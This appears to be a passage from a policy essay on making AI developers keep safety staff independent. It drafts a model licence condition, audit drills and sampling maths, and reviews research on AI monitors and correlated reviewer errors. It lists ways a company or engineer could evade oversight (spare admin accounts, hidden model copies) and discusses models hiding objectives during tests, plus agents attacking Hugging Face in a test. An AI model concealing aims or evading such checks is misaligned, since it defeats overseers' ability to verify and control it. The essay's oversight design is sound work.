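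The provider's leverage usually falls further once the help arrives. The IMF can hold back later instalments, but not money a country has already spent. After the country repays its loan, the IMF stops monitoring the country's central bank, even if important reforms are unfinished. California's one-time permission for OpenAI's restructuring has a similar weakness.

Nuclear fuel should give suppliers more lasting leverage because reactors need regular deliveries. India negotiated protection against a cut-off. The preamble to its IAEA agreement refers to a fuel reserve that would guard against disruption over the lifetime of its reactors. It also says India may take "corrective measures" to keep them running if foreign supplies stop, but does not define those measures. India had good reason to ask for this protection, since it had lost foreign fuel supplies after its 1974 test. But stronger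 protection for the recipient makes a supplier's threat of a cut-off less effective.

Payment in stages works best if each stage depends on a change that the supplier can check and that would be hard to reverse. The IMF could, for example, hold back an instalment until parliament passed a law making the central bank independent, which a later government could repeal only with another vote. A government could much more easily make and break a promise to respect the bank's independence.

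### Conditional help in AI

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and to explain how the company would carry it out.

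The Charter says a typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It has no similar test for whether a rival is safety-conscious. It does not specify who would inspect the rival, whether the rival's safety staff would need any independence, or what would happen if the rival later weakened that staff. It leaves these details to case-by-case agreements.

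The IMF may be too reluctant to stop helping a borrower, whereas OpenAI would probably be too reluctant to start helping a competitor, because it would have to abandon its own product to do so. Without a test written in advance, it could always justify refusing by finding some fault in the rival's safety practices. If it did help, the order of events would matter a great deal, because OpenAI could withdraw its engineers from a joint project but could not take back research methods or model weights it had already shared.

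The US government briefly offered AI companies federal land for large data centres. Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden signed in January 2025, directed agencies to lease the sites. Companies that wanted one would have to meet standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and evaluate the national security implications of models developed there. These conditions did not require a company's safety staff to be independent of its product teams.

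A government offering land has considerable leverage before construction begins, because it can choose another applicant. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a data centre, the threat of eviction is much less believable. Biden's order did not last long enough to test this, because President Donald Trump revoked it in July 2025 in an order meant to speed up permits for data centres. A security condition in a signed lease could have survived the revocation, but conditions that existed only in Biden's order lapsed.

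## Writing and testing a separation condition for an AI developer

Neither OpenAI's Charter nor Biden's order on data centres contained a testable condition on a developer's safety staff. The condition below is for a fictional developer, Larkfield AI, which wants a national regulator's permission to deploy its next model.

### A model condition

The permission lasts a year. It covers moving a model from research into internal use, releasing it to customers, and restarting any run that safety staff have halted. Throughout the year, Larkfield must meet these terms:

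1. Only the board's safety committee can appoint, dismiss or set the pay of the head of safety and the head of security. It also settles disputes between them. Nobody on the committee manages a launch or earns a bonus tied to revenue.
2. If either head objects to a piece of work in writing, it stops. Only the committee can lift the stop, and it must send its reasons to the regulator within two working days.
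3. The committee sets both functions' staff numbers, budgets and computing time a year ahead, and raises them if reviews exceed the plan. No operating manager can change a reviewer's pay or move her to other work.
4. Both functions collect logs and test results directly from Larkfield's systems. Any employee may speak privately to the regulator's examiner.
5. Releasing a model, restarting a halted run or switching off a monitor requires a credential that only the safety function holds. Operating teams can always go back to a version that safety staff have already approved.

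The exception in the fifth term lets engineers withdraw a faulty update without waiting for a signature.

An override is improper if work continues despite an objection that the committee has not lifted, or if a manager gets an objection withdrawn by threatening the reviewer's pay or job. The committee does not breach the condition by overruling a reviewer on the record, even if it turns out to be wrong. Under this definition, the examiner does not have to decide who was right about the model, which she may lack the expertise to do.

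The regulator chooses the examiner and pays her from a levy on developers. She decides which files to examine, whom to interview and on which days. If Larkfield refuses her a record without a good reason, she assumes the record would have counted against the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such adverse inferences, which are already established practice in financial auditing.

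If a record is missing, Larkfield has 30 days to correct its procedures. After an improper override, it cannot make new releases until the examiner confirms a remedy, but models already in use keep running unless she finds them dangerous. As with the FAA's partial measures against Boeing, a limited penalty like this is more credible than a threat to close the company.

### What the examiner looks for

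| Dimension | Evidence | How Larkfield could stage or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Appointment letters, pay decisions, committee minutes and earlier drafts | The committee signs whatever the chief executive puts in front of it |
| Power to stop work | Every objection, its outcome and the launch date planned at the time | Reviewers object only to launches that are already late; serious objections stay oral |
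| Budget and staffing | Reviews per reviewer, computing time requested and received, transfers | Launches double while headcount stays level; a critic gets a "promotion" to another team |
| Access to information | A log that the examiner names and a reviewer retrieves while she watches | Managers settle disputes by phone or copy in a lawyer so that they can claim privilege |
| Control of technical systems | A list of credentials, an attempted dummy release and a live halt | An engineer keeps a spare administrator account or a second copy of the model |

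Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, from operational information, such as interviews and incident records. Structural documents describe how a company intends to work. Larkfield could produce a flawless set of them within a week, so the examiner should treat them as claims to test.

Pay records are most useful when she starts from disputes. She lists everyone who objected to a launch in the past two years and compares their raises, bonuses and transfers with those of colleagues who did not. The groups will be small and any difference could be chance, but she can use it to decide whom to interview. Auditors of Huawei's evaluation centre rated the company's control over the centre director's bonus a low-level weakness, but it would count as a failure under Larkfield's first term.

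Among the stop decisions, withdrawn objections deserve the most attention. When the committee overrules a reviewer, it records its decision and reasons, but a withdrawal may be recorded in a single line. The examiner should ask what changed between the objection and its withdrawal, since it could have been a new test result or a call from the head of product. She should also check how much each stop disrupted the developer's plans, because a stop that delays an otherwise punctual launch by three weeks is much better evidence of independence than one that falls within an existing delay.

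Interviews can reveal pressure that nobody wrote down. She picks names at random, includes people who have left, and in a small team interviews everyone for the same length of time, so that managers cannot tell who complained. Apollo's terms with OpenAI do not give this privacy to staff outside the approved list. If only one person knew a fact, citing the interview would still identify them, so she can use it to learn which record to request and cite the record instead. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would help her find the teams under most pressure, though it could not prove that a particular override happened.

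The live halt takes an hour or so:

1. On a day she has not announced, the examiner picks a running model from Larkfield's computing records.
2. She asks the head of safety, or whoever is standing in that day, to order a halt.
3. She times how long the model takes to stop producing output.
4. She asks an engineer from the operating team to restart it, which should fail.
5. She searches the computing records for copies that are still running.

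She should run the drill on a model that only employees use, at a quiet hour, to avoid harming customers. The drill can show that the switch works and that safety staff control it, but not that they would be willing to use it the night before a launch, so she also needs the record of real stops.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share *p* of Larkfield's decisions involves an improper override, the examiner recognises every one from the record, and the decisions are independent. The chance that one decision has no improper override is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* decisions all have none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She therefore finds at least one override with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If she can recognise only some overrides, *p* falls to the share of decisions with an override she can recognise. The table assumes that 5 percent of decisions involve an improper override.

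| Decisions reviewed | She recognises every override | She recognises half | She recognises a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 26% | 11% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 119 | Over 99% | 95% | 70% |
| 299 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

Major releases are too rare for this. Gomez and colleagues put roughly 110 days between them, so 59 releases would take almost 18 years and 119 would take almost 36. She should therefore read every release file. Even then, she can learn little about the company's habits from a clean record. After twelve clean releases in a row, which would take more than three and a half years, the override rate could still be as high as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence.

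That is why the permission also covers moves into internal use and restarts, and why the fifth term covers changes to monitors. Larkfield might make hundreds of these decisions a year. Most will be routine, so the examiner should concentrate on the ones made under pressure. If managers improperly override a fifth of the objections raised in the week before a planned launch, reviewing 14 of those objections gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one improper override. She still needs to review some decisions chosen at random, because managers who knew her method could shift their overrides to quieter weeks.

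Selective logging is harder to overcome. A manager who breaks the rule has good reason not to record it, and if no override is recorded, an inspector cannot find one however many files she reads. Interviews and automatic system logs might still reveal it.

Correlated decisions also weaken the result. Suppose she reviews 60 decisions, five from each of 12 launches, and each launch manager overrides reviewers either all five times or never. She then has 12 independent observations instead of 60, and her chance of finding an override falls from 95 percent to 46 percent. Researchers can also mistake correlated cases for independent ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a finding about AI code review that was withdrawn after a correction for clustered cases.

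### Four levels of assurance

The strength of an examiner's conclusions depends on what she sees and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see of the organisation | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
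| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, staff from several functions | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Any decision as it happens; internal messages about safety and security | Extremely sophisticated deception or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

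"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. An AAL-1 audit could confirm Larkfield's organisation chart but little else about separation. An AAL-2 audit could establish that the company followed its approval procedure for a particular release, so the condition needs at least an AAL-2 audit.

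The best objection is that AAL-2 auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so Larkfield could commit its worst offence, staging the separation, and still earn a respectable certificate. The main obstacles to the upper levels are technical, such as the need for logs and hardware that nobody can secretly alter. But Larkfield's regulator could already demand unannounced visits, short-notice interviews and auditors whom the company does not pay, because these require no new technology.

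Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. Larkfield might guard its public model strictly while a research model with wider permissions runs without any approval. The examiner therefore picks the model for the halt test from computing records instead of a list that Larkfield supplies.

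### Designing internal audit

Between the examiner's visits, Larkfield could use its own internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues analyse the choices it would face.

An audit limited to governance is the cheapest kind, and its findings stay valid longest, but it can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Larkfield's auditors should therefore test credentials and monitors as well as read minutes.

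In-house auditors know the company and keep sensitive material inside it. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to send it that material. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. The mix of in-house and outside auditors can change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

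Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas and suit slow-changing matters such as reporting lines. But AI companies reorganise quickly, and Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. If a launch went ahead without a safety signature, Larkfield's auditors could do an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks. Daily automated checks could detect changes to system permissions.

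More frequent audits take safety staff away from their work, but the more basic problem is that the auditor is another employee whose independence must be verified. Managers who can pressure a safety reviewer can probably pressure an auditor too. This is a strong argument against relying on internal audit alone, but a weaker one when an outside examiner also visits, because she can check one chief auditor's pay and files far more easily than those of every reviewer. The auditor's reports also give her dated evidence from throughout the year, which would be hard to fabricate just before a visit.

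### What behavioural tests cannot verify

Separation matters more if tests of the model leave room for judgement. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests leave a lot of room. Some laws and policies call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but a behavioural test records only what the model does. A model that conceals an objective during the test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so passing more tests cannot prove that the objective is absent.

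They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence does not support the claim. None of the seven laws and policies they analyse most closely consistently matches its claims to the access that independent verifiers have. That result depends partly on their judgement about what access verifiers should have, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments in their full inventory against the primary texts.

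To address this, they propose adding evidence from inside the model, starting with voluntary pilots. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a property. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They would combine probes with experiments that alter parts of the model and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They consider the strongest objection to be that this evidence could also be fragile, because a probe can give consistent results without detecting what drives the behaviour. They answer that agreement among several methods is more convincing than any one of them, and that governments should narrow their claims if the pilots fail.

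A better objection for a regulator is that safe use may not require proof that a model has no hidden aim. Larkfield can limit what a model can reach and monitor what it does, which keeps the risk low even if the model has such an aim. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the laws often require evidence of whether a hidden aim exists, which these controls don't provide. They are right, but a regulator can instead require evidence that the risk is low. The controls only work if operating teams cannot switch them off to meet a deadline, which is another reason for Larkfield's fifth term.

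The argument also applies to the company. If Larkfield behaves well only while the examiner is there, its records from those days will look like an honest company's. She can at least ask former employees what happened on the other days.

### Moving the controls outside the company

A more radical answer to a conflict of interest is to take the safeguards away from the developer. Palmer, Potter and colleagues propose this in *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, based on a prototype firewall for language models. One layer inspects each request before the model receives it, and another inspects the answer and replaces dangerous passages. Since the firewall handles only text going in and out, its operator could change the rules without retraining the model. The system also logs each intervention in a way that would reveal later tampering. An outside reviewer could confirm which rule applied without reading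 the user's text.

They argue that a government agency, a certification body or another independent organisation should hold these controls. Safeguards use computing power, slow answers and block things customers would pay for, so a developer is always under pressure to relax them. Larkfield's separate safety unit would reduce that pressure but not remove it, because the unit's staff would still depend on the company's success.

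The prototype supports only part of the proposal. Its design shows how controls could be technically separate from a model, but not that an outside body would run them better. Palmer and colleagues also report no measurements of how many attacks the prototype stops or how many harmless requests it blocks.

Larkfield's staff have more expertise than an outside body would and can act faster. They know how their model fails, and they can issue a new filter on the afternoon they discover an attack. An outside body would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, though if it served several developers it could use an attack on one to protect the rest. Keeping the filter within the company is also more secure, since an outside body that handled everyone's requests would be an attractive target, and one fault there could cut off every customer. A text filter would also miss some of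 the most serious incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and engineers who have a model's weights can run it without the firewall.

The most serious problem with a single outside controller is that it would concentrate power. It would decide what millions of people could ask, and a government that wanted a safeguard loosened would have to press only one office instead of several companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against one central regulator and proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse. This would spread power more widely, but developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards meant to prevent this "race to the bottom".

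Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend a different compromise, in which an independent evaluation body decides how widely each AI system is available. They consider developers fast but unverified, and regulators authoritative but slow and coarse.

Larkfield's regulator could divide the controls according to how much harm a delay would do. The company's safety unit would run the filters and could tighten them or halt the model immediately. An outside body would keep its own copy of the log, and Larkfield would need that body's consent to loosen rules on a short list of grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The main drawback would be for people whose harmless requests the filters blocked, because mistakes would take longer to correct. A deadline for the outside body's answer would limit that delay.

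### When reviewers and operating teams use the same model

None of these arrangements guarantees that engineers and reviewers will make different mistakes if they rely on the same AI. Suppose Larkfield's engineers use its model to write the code that isolates dangerous tests, and the safety reviewers use the same model to check that code. The reviewers may have their own budget and reporting line but still miss whatever the model misses. METR faced a version of this problem when it used a model from the family behind the Hugging Face attack to help investigate that attack.

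If two independent checks each miss one flaw in ten, both will miss one in a hundred. If they always miss the same flaws, both will miss one in ten, and the second check adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI-written code and warns that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are not independent.

Using a different model for the second of two checks helps, but giving it different evidence may help more. In an experiment in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), an action went ahead only if two automated checks both approved it. The table shows how often they approved an unsafe action.

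| | Both checks used the same information source | The checks used independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

When every source was faulty, even different models with separate sources approved 41.4 percent. For Larkfield, this suggests that reviewers need raw logs they collect themselves more than they need another company's model. If they read only the operating team's summary, changing the model won't reveal what the summary leaves out.

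Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. The improvement may come from the other company's model being more capable, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by that model alone.

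Switching suppliers does not guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) fairly objects that most models get hard questions wrong, so shared errors do not prove that the models depend on a common cause. This objection affects the explanation for shared errors more than the danger they pose, because a flaw that both of Larkfield's models miss will still get through, even if they miss it only because it is hard to see.

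There is less reason to fear that a model will favour its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports only one clear case of self-preference when models compared original pieces of code, and traces such preferences to surface style. General leniency seems a bigger problem. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers wrongly accepted far more code changes than they wrongly rejected, however much effort the researchers told them to use.

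An examiner also needs to know which models helped with the work and which helped review it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records of AI-reviewed code rarely identify the underlying models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Larkfield's condition should therefore have a sixth term requiring the company to record which models helped with each piece of work and each review, and requiring a person to read a random sample of the evidence without AI help. For changes to test isolation, reviewers must also get a check from an unrelated model. They can run one with published weights on Larkfield's own machines, so no code has to leave the company.

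The examiner can test this term by planting 100 known flaws. If the engineers' checks and the reviewers' checks each miss ten, and the two sets of checks are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have eight or nine in common, the safety review is catching only one or two of the flaws the engineers missed, no matter who sets the reviewers' pay.
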